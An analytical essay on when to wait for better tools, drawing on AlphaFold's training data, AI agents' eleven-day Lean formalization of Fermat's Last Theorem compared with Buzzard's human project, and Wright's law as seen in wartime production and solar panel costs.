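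Nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. Where the two differed, Moult could not always tell whether the prediction or the experiment was wrong. AlphaFold did worse on proteins whose neighbors in a larger complex distort their shape. At the time, DeepMind needed up to several days for a prediction. By 2021, one of its models could process a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute, not counting the search for related sequences.

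### The structure Lupas could not solve

The best-known story from CASP14 is about a receptor in the cell membrane of an archaeon, a single-celled organism. Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology and one of the assessors, had tried to find its structure for almost ten years. He told a reporter that AlphaFold's model "gave us our structure in half an hour". His group already had a crystal and X-ray data, but they could not turn the data into a map without the model.

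A detector records how bright each spot is but not the phase of the X-rays, meaning where each wave was in its cycle when it arrived. Researchers need both to calculate the map. One solution is molecular replacement, in which researchers take a model of a similar protein, place it in the crystal by computer and calculate the phases it would produce. They combine these phases with the measured brightness to get a first map, then correct the model until it fits their measurements. This works only if the model closely resembles the real protein, and the group had not found one that did.

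In August 2020 the assessors were discussing the predictions of an anonymous entrant, group 427. One of them said the group had either almost solved the folding problem or somehow cheated. Lupas's group offered its receptor as a test, because nobody had its structure yet and so no entrant could have looked it up. Group 427, which turned out to be DeepMind, scored around 80 on it, and the next best teams scored around 55. The other teams' models had the general shape right but contained too many local errors for molecular replacement, whereas AlphaFold's model worked readily.

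AlphaFold therefore made the experimental data interpretable. The data could also improve the prediction, because a score of 80 leaves errors that researchers can correct against their own measurements. AlphaFold overtook the decade of attempts to find the phases, but if the group had put off the whole project until 2020, it would still have had to make the protein, crystallize it and measure the crystal to determine the structure by experiment.

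The decade also shows a limit of the wait calculation, which assumes that each year of work finishes part of the job. Ten years of failed attempts at phasing may have ruled out some methods, but they brought researchers hardly any closer to the structure.

Other laboratories have since used AlphaFold in the same way. *AlphaFold two years on* cites cases in which molecular replacement succeeded with an AlphaFold model after every candidate from the public archive had failed. David Baker's group at the University of Washington had already shown in 2007 that a good computer model could sometimes supply the phases, but few models were good enough at the time. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes software that now automates much of the process. The software fits a prediction to the crystal data, then uses the improved model to make a better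 prediction.

### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of structures that began in 1971. The version that Jumper and colleagues describe used only structures released by April 30, 2018. That was fewer than the often-cited figure of about 170,000, which is roughly how many the archive held in late 2020.

During training, the network received the sequence of a protein, or a stretch of up to 256 amino acids, along with related sequences from other organisms. It predicted the position of every atom except hydrogen. The training program compared the prediction with the structure in the archive and adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the error. It repeated this about ten million times, choosing proteins with many close relatives less often so that they would not dominate. A final stage used longer stretches. Training took about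 eleven days and used structures that, as EMBL notes, laboratories had built up over 60 years.

DeepMind also made some of its own training data. It used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of three-quarters predictions and one-quarter experimental structures. This improved accuracy considerably, but the early version had also been trained on the archive.

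The related sequences came from other public databases. DeepMind and its collaborators assembled one with 2.2 billion protein sequences, many of them from DNA found in soil and seawater. Removing this database alone would have lowered the average CASP14 score by 0.4 points, and removing another large collection alone would have lowered it by 0.7, but removing both would have lowered it by 6.1. AlphaFold's accuracy also drops sharply for a protein with fewer than about 30 related sequences. AlphaFold could not have worked nearly as well before genome sequencing became cheap, no matter how many structures laboratories had solved.

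Laboratories had good reasons to keep their structures private, since a competitor could use the coordinates without having done the work. Michalska and Joachimiak (2021) report in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* that crystallographers agreed in 1989 on guidelines for depositing structures, and that funding agencies and journals later adopted published rules. The rules also covered quality checks. When DeepMind began its work, it could download decades of results in a common format instead of asking thousands of laboratories for them. Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022) add in *The evolution of structural genomics* that a single archive allowed rival modelers to agree on what counted as the right answer.

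Moult says CASP's blind tests showed researchers which methods looked promising and which to abandon. The 2018 test, for example, established that neural networks could extract distances from related sequences, which encouraged many groups to work on such networks. CASP also made AlphaFold's success believable. If DeepMind had announced the same accuracy on published structures, other researchers would have had good reason to doubt it after the false successes of the early 1990s. Each test depended on laboratories that had done the experiments and were willing to hold back their results for a few months.

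### How many structures did it need?

DeepMind did not publish the code for training AlphaFold 2, so Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, wrote their own version and trained it from scratch. Trained on about 132,000 different experimental structures and a set of AlphaFold's predictions, it matched the original. It reached about 90 percent of its final accuracy in the first 3 percent of the training time, which made it practical to retrain it many times on less data.

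In one set of experiments, Ahdritz and colleagues chose random samples of between 1,000 and 17,000 protein chains and trained a new network on each. They left out the predicted structures, because these would have added information from the full archive. They tested each network on nearly 200 recently solved proteins, scoring from 0 to 1 how well the predicted distances between nearby amino acids matched the experimental ones.

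A network trained on 10,000 chains, 7.6 percent of the full set, scored above 0.81 early in training, while one trained on the full set peaked at 0.83 somewhat later. A network trained on 1,000 chains, less than 1 percent of the set, scored 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 test, which used different proteins.

Random samples still contain most kinds of protein, so Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole kinds. They used a standard catalogue that sorts proteins into 1,385 fold types and, more broadly, 42 architectures. The table gives accuracy on the same recently solved proteins.

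| Share of kinds kept | Accuracy when sorted by fold type | Accuracy when sorted by architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

(In both columns, 100 percent leaves out a few kinds that the group had set aside for another test.)

Removing half the fold types from the training data made little difference, but removing nine-tenths of them did more harm than a large cut in the number of structures. About 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types produced a worse network than 5,000 chains chosen at random. Two other networks were trained, one almost entirely on proteins made of coils, called helices, and the other almost entirely on proteins made of flat sheets. Both still scored about 0.7, apparently because the network learns more from small local patterns than from whole shapes. The network trained on few sheets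 put them in roughly the right place but got the details wrong.

These results suggest that AlphaFold 2 could have done without most of the structures in the archive. The Protein Data Bank already held about 10,000 entries in 1999, though many were near-duplicates. But nobody could have built AlphaFold then, because the network designs and chips did not exist and most of the sequences had not been determined. By the late 2010s, the number of structures was probably no longer the bottleneck for prediction.

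The experiments do not show that researchers could have stopped at 10,000 structures and had the same AlphaFold in 2020. The smaller networks trained only briefly, and Ahdritz and colleagues point out that networks trained for such a short time don't learn the rarer structural elements. A fully trained OpenFold reaches 0.90 on the same test, and these runs don't establish whether 10,000 chains would be enough for that. Ahdritz and colleagues also warn that the related sequences contain a good deal of structural information, so a low count of structures understates how much data the network had.

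A better design also lets a model learn from much less data. The first AlphaFold needed over 100,000 protein chains to do about as well as the second could with 1,000. But DeepMind found the better design while it had the whole archive for training and testing, much as OpenAI found its final Dota 2 design during a long first run.

*AgentFold* (2026) uses this efficiency by having AI agents search for better designs of protein-folding models with a training set of just 1,000 chains. Each trial takes little compute because the set is small, but the researchers chose those chains by sorting the archive into families and favoring proteins from small families. They also used ESM, a model already trained on a large number of protein sequences.

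For some proteins, it matters more which structures the archive contains. Fold-switching proteins can shift from one shape to a very different one when conditions change. AlphaFold 2 has predicted both shapes of some of them, but Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, attribute some of these successes to structures in its training set. Another group retrained the network without the alternative shapes. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, the retrained version predicted 57 percent of alternative shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but consistently failed on fold switchers whose second shape was not in its training set.

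### The Protein Structure Initiative

The Protein Structure Initiative, which the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) funded from 2000 to 2015, chose many of its proteins because they were unlike any with a known structure, whereas most laboratories chose proteins they wanted to understand. The program was in effect supplying data for prediction twenty years before AlphaFold, because related proteins usually have similar shapes and one structure from each large family would let researchers model the rest by computer.

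The Protein Structure Initiative spent $270 million in its first five years and solved 1,200 structures, according to Norvell's *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*. That is $225,000 per structure, although much of the money went into building automated laboratories that later became much more productive. The program had solved over 4,800 structures by 2010 and more than 9,400 by the end. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* gives its cost as about $70 million a year. At that rate, the whole program cost around $1 billion, or a little over $100,000 per structure.

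A panel of outside experts that reviewed the program in 2007 praised its automated laboratories and new techniques, many of which other researchers had adopted. NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* also found that 71 percent of the program's protein chains were of a new kind, compared with 16 percent of those solved outside its four large centers. But the panel called the ideas behind the program "seriously flawed". Sequencing kept turning up new protein families, so the work had no natural end, and the new structures had not made computer models much more accurate. Most of the proteins had no clear connection to a biological question. The panel concluded that the large centers were not worth their cost to medical research.

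Supporters disputed nearly all of this. The director of NIGMS replied that most new families were tiny, so a limited number of structures could still cover most proteins. Moult said the program had always aimed to model more proteins, not to make the models more accurate. By one estimate, its structures had made more than 40,000 additional models possible. He also thought the models were improving, with 80 percent of CASP entries close enough to be useful in 2006, up from 60 percent in 2002. Lupas and colleagues, looking back in 2021, saw little overall progress in those years, which fits the panel's view better.

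Janet Smith, who led the panel, compared the program with the Human Genome Project, whose data biologists had used so eagerly that nobody needed to ask whether that project was worthwhile. In 2013 NIGMS announced that it would wind down the Protein Structure Initiative. The institute's new director, Jon Lorsch, preferred to fund research that scientists proposed themselves.

AlphaFold has led some researchers to judge such programs more kindly. Japan's Protein 3000 project, the most expensive life science project the Japanese government had ever funded, solved 3,199 structures. Standley and colleagues argue that its critics judged it too soon, because deep learning depended directly on the wide range of structures that projects like it had set out to provide. Michalska and Joachimiak likewise credit the new folds from these programs with greatly improving the predictions in CASP14. Standley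 and Joachimiak both have an interest in this conclusion, since Standley worked on the Japanese project's data and Joachimiak ran one of the American program's main centers.

The OpenFold results make the strong form of the claim hard to accept. AlphaFold needed laboratories to have solved many different structures, but not necessarily those from any one program. The Protein Structure Initiative's 9,400 structures amount to about 7 percent of the number in OpenFold's training set. They were more varied than most, so their share of the useful information was probably larger. Even so, removing half of all fold types lowered the score by only 0.02. AlphaFold would probably have been almost as accurate without the program, though retraining a network without those structures would be a better test.

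The program deserves more credit for its other contributions. It supplied most of the proteins for the CASP tests of its time, and its automation sped up other laboratories' experiments. The panel criticized it for spending so little on modeling methods compared with experiments. AlphaFold's success supports that criticism, because biologists finally got usable models of most proteins through better modeling rather than through a structure for every family.

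Some structures also proved useful before better prediction arrived. Protein 3000 had solved the structure of a protein with no known function. In 2008, researchers studying a gene involved in inflammation noticed that the protein it encodes had a similar cluster of amino acids. They guessed that the gene's protein was an enzyme that cuts RNA, and experiments confirmed it. The enzyme, now called Regnase-1, turned out to be essential for controlling immune cells.

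### What experiments are still for

Five years after CASP14, Fortune (2025) described AlphaFold and its successors as almost as basic to biochemistry as microscopes and pipettes. Experimental work did not shrink in the first years after AlphaFold appeared. The Protein Data Bank grew from about 170,000 structures in late 2020 to nearly 200,000 in December 2022, roughly 15,000 a year, while laboratories had deposited fewer than 11,000 in 2016. AlphaFold was only one reason for the increase. Cryo-electron microscopy was improving, and the pandemic created urgent work. By the spring of 2021, laboratories had determined over 1,200 structures of proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19, compared with about 20 for the first SARS virus between 2003 and 2007.

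Many structural biologists now treat AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses and use experiments to check them in the cases they care about. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) describe this practice in the title of their paper, *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. Their work also suggests that AlphaFold can supply the phases for a high percentage of crystal structures with little human help. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* that biology still needs experiments.

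AlphaFold 2 predicts one likely shape of a protein, but many biological questions are about how the shape changes or what the protein binds to. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, covers more of these questions. Google DeepMind (2025) says it predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. However, some of these combinations and molecules have far less experimental data than proteins alone. When Ahdritz and colleagues wrote their paper, the Protein Data Bank contained only 1,664 RNA structures. Their results suggest that a good model design can learn from that few structures if related sequences provide similar clues, which they do not for every kind of molecule.

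Those clues are missing for antibodies. Antibodies of the same class look very much alike but attach to different targets, so comparing their sequences reveals little about where each one binds. In 2022 Standley and colleagues tested a version of AlphaFold 2 built for protein complexes on 25 antibodies and their targets. It got three right, and in 20 of the other cases it missed the binding site entirely. The team proposes collecting antibody sequences, along with records of the donors' infections and vaccines, to train later models.

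## Fermat's Last Theorem: a five-year project overtaken in eleven days

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had funding until 2029 to get a computer to check part of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In August 2026, when the project was less than halfway through, a team of AI agents overtook it with a computer-checked proof of the whole theorem, produced in eleven days.

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. Proofs written for people skip steps that an expert can fill in, and they cite older results without proving them. A formal proof has to include all of this, down to the axioms. Buzzard works in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Lean's users share a library called Mathlib, whose theorems anyone can use without proving them again. By April 2026 Mathlib had 2.25 million lines of code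 and had taken eight and a half years to write, according to Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*. It covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and parts of several master's courses, according to Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat’s Last Theorem*.

### Buzzard's plan

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed it around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, after repairing a gap with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. The proof supposes that a solution exists for some prime exponent, which would define a curve with unusual properties. Barry Mazur's work from the 1970s shows that certain symmetries of this curve cannot split into simpler ones. Wiles showed that the curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly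 symmetric kind of function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that the curve would also correspond to a modular form of a particularly simple type, but none of that type exist.

The proof, with everything it relies on, is 2,000 to 3,000 pages long. When Buzzard applied for a grant in 2023, formalization projects typically covered a few hundred pages at most. He therefore promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, which he would assume for the time being. In his slides *On the ingredients for Fermat*, he describes this as formalizing Wiles's paper but not its references. The EPSRC, which funds engineering and physical science research in Britain, gave him about £1 million for five years from October 2024.

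Buzzard had four reasons for the project. He wanted to test what systems like Lean can do and to teach Lean the objects of the Langlands program, a large set of open questions in number theory. He also wanted to make the proof interactive, so that readers could explore it. The least important reason was that part of him wanted to check that the proof was right, though he told his audience not to take this too seriously.

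Buzzard spent most of 2025 working with colleagues on a space of automorphic forms, functions that are central to the Langlands program. They defined the space in Lean and proved that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so he could have assumed it, but he thought these objects belonged in Mathlib.

### Primes and spheres

AI systems were meanwhile starting to finish formalizations that people had begun. The prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are below a large number, and its strong form also bounds the error in that estimate. In January 2024, Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich started a project to formalize the strong form, but after 18 months they had made only partial progress. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its AI system, Gauss, had finished the job in three weeks. Gauss worked from mathematicians' written plans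 and needed expert guidance, so the three weeks don't include all the human work.

The next case was sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal spheres can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions and, with four colleagues, in 24. A human team was already formalizing the eight-dimensional proof from a blueprint, a plan that splits a proof into small statements and records how they depend on each other. Math Inc. completed that formalization in February 2026. In March it formalized the 24-dimensional proof, which had no human blueprint, apparently in a week and in 200,000 lines of code. By then, AI could evidently work without such a blueprint, at least on a proof closely related to one it had just formalized.

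Math Inc. had finished the eight-dimensional proof first, but the human team, who knew the subject best, carried on with their own. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) recount in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the team tried to clean up Math Inc.'s AI-generated code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw the code away. The team then did the work properly, still with a lot of help from AI.

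When Buzzard gave the April 2026 talk, researchers at Meta had just formalized a 700-page textbook in a week, using 13,000 AI agents at a cost of $100,000. He joked that he could spend the grant money on a cruise around the world, come back in 2028 and let the tools available by then formalize the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem in a week.

He had a serious reason not to do so. Every AI success up to then had used definitions that were already in Mathlib or took a line or two to write. Fermat's Last Theorem needs many longer definitions that Mathlib lacked. A good definition can take months of thought, because everything built on it depends on how it is formulated. When Buzzard asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, one of the objects in his proof, its first two attempts were wrong and its third was nearly right. He challenged the companies to formalize Mazur's 150-page proof,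 and said he saw no path to formalizing all of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029.

### Eleven days in August

Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, finished the proof four months later. The run began on August 7, 2026, and ended on the evening of August 17, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511, and wrote about 13 million lines of code. Anthropic reports that they produced about six billion output tokens, or word fragments, in the process. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the attempt, occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon.

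In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic attributes the later success to Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng's group at Columbia University. The failed attempts still supplied about 7 percent of the final code, not counting boilerplate.

According to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), when agents fill gaps in a shared set of files, a change in one file forces the computer to recheck every file that depends on it, and agents who edit the same files get in each other's way. The Prove2Me platform instead stores each statement separately from its proof and never changes a published statement. An agent that can't prove a hard theorem directly can prove it by assuming several simpler statements, which then join a shared map as open tasks for any agent. Shortly after 10 p.m. on August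 17, an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds the platform had marked everything that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Agents also checked one another's statements, since nobody can prove a false one. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma, and another then found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

The agents overestimated how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, and they finished it that evening. Later, an agent took on a step that another had estimated would take weeks. It finished in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because it had already proved the hard part for another purpose.

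AI-generated Lean code needs extra tests before anyone can rely on it, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. One danger is that the formal statement may not mean the same thing as its English version. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 percent of proved statements were faithful. The risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose short statement was already in Mathlib. An outside tool confirmed that Claude had proved exactly the intended statement, and a second, independent checker accepted the whole proof.

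Buzzard compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also looked for signs that Claude had exploited a bug in Lean. An agent picked out roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, which turned out to define a harmless shortcut.

### What Claude took from earlier work

Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument, so the mathematics was about thirty years old. Its Lean code drew on Mathlib, Buzzard's project and an earlier formalization of the theorem for regular primes.

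That earlier formalization, by Alex Best and colleagues, covered the odd prime exponents that Claude's main argument did not. *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena Project blog, explains that the main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and Fermat had proved the case of 4, which left the odd primes up to 13. These are all regular, since the smallest irregular prime is 37.

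Buzzard's project supplied the plan for the opening steps, which reduce the theorem to a few deeper results. Claude also adapted 106 files from his project and the regular-prime formalization, according to Anthropic, which gives only the combined figure. These make up less than 0.2 percent of the finished proof's 60,474 files. That share understates their importance a little, because some of Buzzard's files concern the technique at the center of Wiles's argument. But the agents themselves built most of what Mathlib lacked, including modular curves and much of the theory around them. They could probably have replaced the borrowed files with a few more days of work.

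Mathlib would have been much harder to replace. The whole proof depends on it, using 8,312 of its files (Ullrich, 2026). Claude probably learned to write Lean partly from Mathlib, which makes up a large share of the few million lines of Lean code in existence. Line count is a poor way to compare Mathlib with the agents' work. Every two days the agents wrote as many lines as there are in all of Mathlib, but about two in five of the theorem statements in Claude's proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another of those files. Mathlib's contributors spent much of their eight and a half years choosing definitions that would work together.

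### What the human project still owes

Buzzard writes that Claude's proof achieves some of his project's aims and goes much further in one respect, by also proving the older results he had planned to assume. But he had also promised the EPSRC that he would add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, which he is still doing, and create an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document, and Claude formalized the older proof in any case.

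Claude's code can't go into Mathlib as it stands. Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with Buzzard's project, and published the answer. It lists a number of faults:

- The published code has no comments, and its internal names are hard for people to follow.
- Most of the big theorems appear only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs, whereas Mathlib wants the general version, proved once.
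- One basic lemma appears separately in more than 300 files.
- When the team moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 19 percent of the proof files needed individual repair.

Even much better code would have to wait for human reviewers. Mathlib had around 3,000 proposed additions pending in September, and The Next Web reports that Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI. Its reviewers are also reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of the AI-generated code they receive is poor. In Claude's comparison, the code's most promising use is as a worked example for people writing the same material for Mathlib themselves.

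In a statement for Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard said that the proof's many layers showed AI formalizations were now robust enough to build on. Six weeks later, he and six other specialists wrote that the proof's code "probably has little ongoing value". Both statements can be true, because Claude's agents built on each other's theorems thousands of times, while mathematicians have little reason to build on special cases that they can't easily read.

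Avigad and colleagues argue that merely confirming a theorem adds little when nobody seriously doubted it. Buzzard was 99.9 percent sure of Fermat's Last Theorem before the run, and he says we learn essentially nothing mathematically from the result. A formal proof of a new theorem is worth more, even if it is just as hard to read. In November 2026 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The proof is about 17 million lines long, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). At first it existed only as Lean code, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but could not yet follow the argument.

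### Should Buzzard have waited?

Nothing Buzzard knew when he planned the project would have justified waiting. In 2023, AI systems were just beginning to write Python code. They could learn from billions of lines of Python but only millions of lines of Lean, and there was no large collection of proofs in both English and Lean to train on. By the wait calculation, postponing a five-year job finishes it sooner only if the tools double in speed in less than about three and a half years (5 × 0.693). Automatic formalization barely worked at the time, so nobody could have estimated its doubling time.

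He could also change tools midway, so starting early was unlikely to delay the finish. It did create extra work, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing and someone has to keep old code working. But a newer tool can use anything already written, as Claude did with Buzzard's files.

In hindsight, he should have waited if all he wanted was a checked proof. Claude finished 22 months into the 60-month project, when he would have spent about £370,000 of the grant if he had been spending it evenly. Claude used so little of his work that the proof would probably have been finished at almost the same time without his project.

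The Next Web estimates that six billion tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. That is well below the grant, but it isn't what Anthropic paid, and it leaves out the cost of staff and of developing Prove2Me. The grant was also meant to pay for more than a proof. Claude's run tested Lean and checked the argument, which were two of Buzzard's four reasons for the project. The Langlands material is still not in Mathlib, and the interactive proof doesn't exist.

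The way Buzzard had organized the work also meant that he lost little by being overtaken. By assuming the results of the 1980s, he had put off most of the 2,000 to 3,000 pages. In April 2026 he declined to work on the definitions that only those older results needed, because they would have been a huge distraction. Claude did that part in August. Buzzard had spent 2025 on material for Mathlib, which Claude's proof doesn't replace, and the formal proof of the main modern theorem had barely begun. He put off the older results mainly because he wanted a job he could finish in five years, whereas the planners of the Human Genome Project put off most of the sequencing because they expected better machines.

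He could hardly have timed a wait correctly anyway. Few people knew more about the problem, yet in April 2026 he still could not see how anyone would finish it by 2029. Others have made larger errors. DeepTech reports that about a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao publicly estimated that people and AI would solve it together around 2050. Someone who decided in 2024 to wait for AI would have had no sound basis for starting in 2026 rather than 2036.

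Buzzard now has to decide whether to put off the rest. AI can already help him write it, as it helped the sphere packing team, and next year's models will presumably help more. But reviewers have to read whatever he adds to Mathlib, and faster writing doesn't shorten their queue. He has said he does not intend to stop.

### Mathematicians at the start of their careers

Someone whose thesis depends on a single theorem has less to fall back on than Buzzard, who would still have a job and two promises to keep if he lost the race to a full proof. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in their research until ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt, which made the student wonder what the point of it all was. A postdoctoral researcher told Buzzard they were thinking of leaving research.

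Such reactions seem to be common. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, anonymously surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. About 70 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, and so before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3 percent expected getting an academic post to be harder.

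The true shares may be lower. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, and people worried about AI had more reason to fill it in. People who say they are less likely to stay may also not leave.

These mathematicians have already started their projects, unlike a crew caught in Kennedy's incentive trap. They can't easily pause until the tools stabilize, because their funding lasts only a few years and they need results to get the next job. Many are instead changing tools midway, often reluctantly. DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, but that over 60 percent paid for a subscription themselves. About 17 percent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan.

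## Progress that depends on people who do not wait

Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days partly because the people who wrote Mathlib had not waited for a better tool. The wait calculation leaves such people out by making the speed of tools depend only on the date, so anyone who waits ten years gets ten years of improvement. If tools improve because people build, buy and use them, one project can still wait safely, but if a whole field waits, its tools may not improve at all.

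### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a pattern in the cost of building airplanes. Each time the total number built doubled, the cost of the next one fell by the same share. Economists call this Wright's law, or the learning curve. If the first unit costs *C*₁, the cost after *Q* units is

*C* = *C*₁ × *Q*^(−*b*)

The exponent *b* determines how steeply the cost falls. If the cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, 2^(−*b*) equals 0.8, so *b* is about 0.32. Time doesn't appear in the formula.

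Suppose manufacturers have built 1,000 units of a machine and now charge $100 for each. The table shows the price under three patterns of sales.

| Years from now | Total output doubles every two years | Steady sales of 500 a year | No sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $80 | $80 | $100 |
| 6 | $51 | $64 | $100 |
| 14 | $21 | $51 | $100 |
| 30 | $3.50 | $41 | $100 |

When total output keeps doubling at a regular pace, the price halves about every six years. A buyer who looked only at how the price changed over time would see ordinary exponential improvement and could use the wait calculation. If sales stay constant instead, each 20 percent fall in price takes twice as long as the one before. If everybody waits for the machine to get cheaper, nobody buys it and the price does not fall.

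### Experience or the passage of time?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for falling costs on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum and beer. They fitted each formula to the early part of a technology's record and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed share every year regardless of output.

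The two laws forecast almost equally well because total output in nearly all these industries grew at a steady exponential rate. If output doubles every three years, a 20 percent fall in cost per doubling is also a 20 percent fall every three years. Nagy and colleagues say that telling the laws apart would require industries with a different pattern of growth, and their data included too few of them. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found much the same with 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They point out that total output is a running sum, so even large swings in yearly production have little effect on its growth.

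A learning curve can appear even where experience has no effect. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives an example in which research makes solar panels 20 percent cheaper every two years, however many people buy, and each price cut doubles demand. A chart of price against total output then shows a 20 percent fall per doubling, as Wright's law predicts. But the lower prices caused the extra sales, so a government could not have made panels cheaper by buying more of them.

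American arms production in the Second World War comes close to an experiment that would separate the effect of cumulative output from the effect of time. Battlefield needs determined demand, and officials put speed of delivery ahead of price. Production of many weapons rose sharply, leveled off and then fell, so cumulative output no longer grew steadily over time. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Production had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labor hours per car kept falling.

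In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected three sets of wartime records and estimated how much of each fall in cost came from experience with the product and how much from a general trend over time. The last column below converts their estimates into the fall in cost per doubling of output, excluding the trend over time.

| Records | Share of the fall due to experience | Fall per doubling |
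|---|---|---|
| Hours of labor for 152 products, mostly aircraft | 67% | 14% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 40% | 4% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 46% | 7% |

Experience and time mattered about equally. The result for contract prices is the weakest, since the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own trend over time. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had gained before the war, and they had no data on research spending. The fall per doubling is much smaller for military products in general than for aircraft, the industry in which Wright found his law.

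If half the improvement in tools came from use, tools would take twice as long to double in speed if everyone waited, so a field would gain much less by waiting. In the earlier 40-year example, waiting until year 15 would then bring the finish forward by about one year instead of eleven. If all the improvement came from use, the same wait would delay the finish by fifteen years.

### Who paid for cheap solar panels

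Solar panels are the best-known case of Wright's law. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that their price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while the total capacity ever installed grew from 0.3 megawatts to about 579,000. It estimates that the price fell by about 20 percent each time that capacity doubled, which agrees with the average of many studies, but these start and end figures give about 24 percent.

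*Guest Contribution* (Nemet, 2019) summarizes Nemet's book on how solar power became cheap and describes how countries paid in turn. An American corporate laboratory made the first practical solar cell in 1954, and the US government paid for research and bought panels in the 1970s. Japanese electronics companies found small markets for solar cells in the 1980s, and in 1994 Japan launched the first large subsidy for rooftop panels. In 2000 Germany introduced a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for solar electricity, which quadrupled the market. Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of them trained in Australia, then built enormous factories.

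The earliest buyers paid the most per watt but only a small share of the total. If the price had fallen smoothly between the 1976 and 2019 figures, buyers would have spent roughly $4 billion on the first 400 megawatts or so, bringing the price down to about $6 a watt, and about $350 billion on the remaining panels. Some early buyers had no reason to wait. Nemet told WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, that the American space program would pay about ten times the usual rate for solar electricity because it had few other ways to get power in space.

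Germany had other ways to get electricity. By the mid-2010s it was spending about 10 billion euros a year on solar power, according to Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016). Power from panels installed before 2009 cost it close to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 10 cents for power from new ones. A country that only wanted solar electricity for itself would have got about five times as much for its money by waiting.

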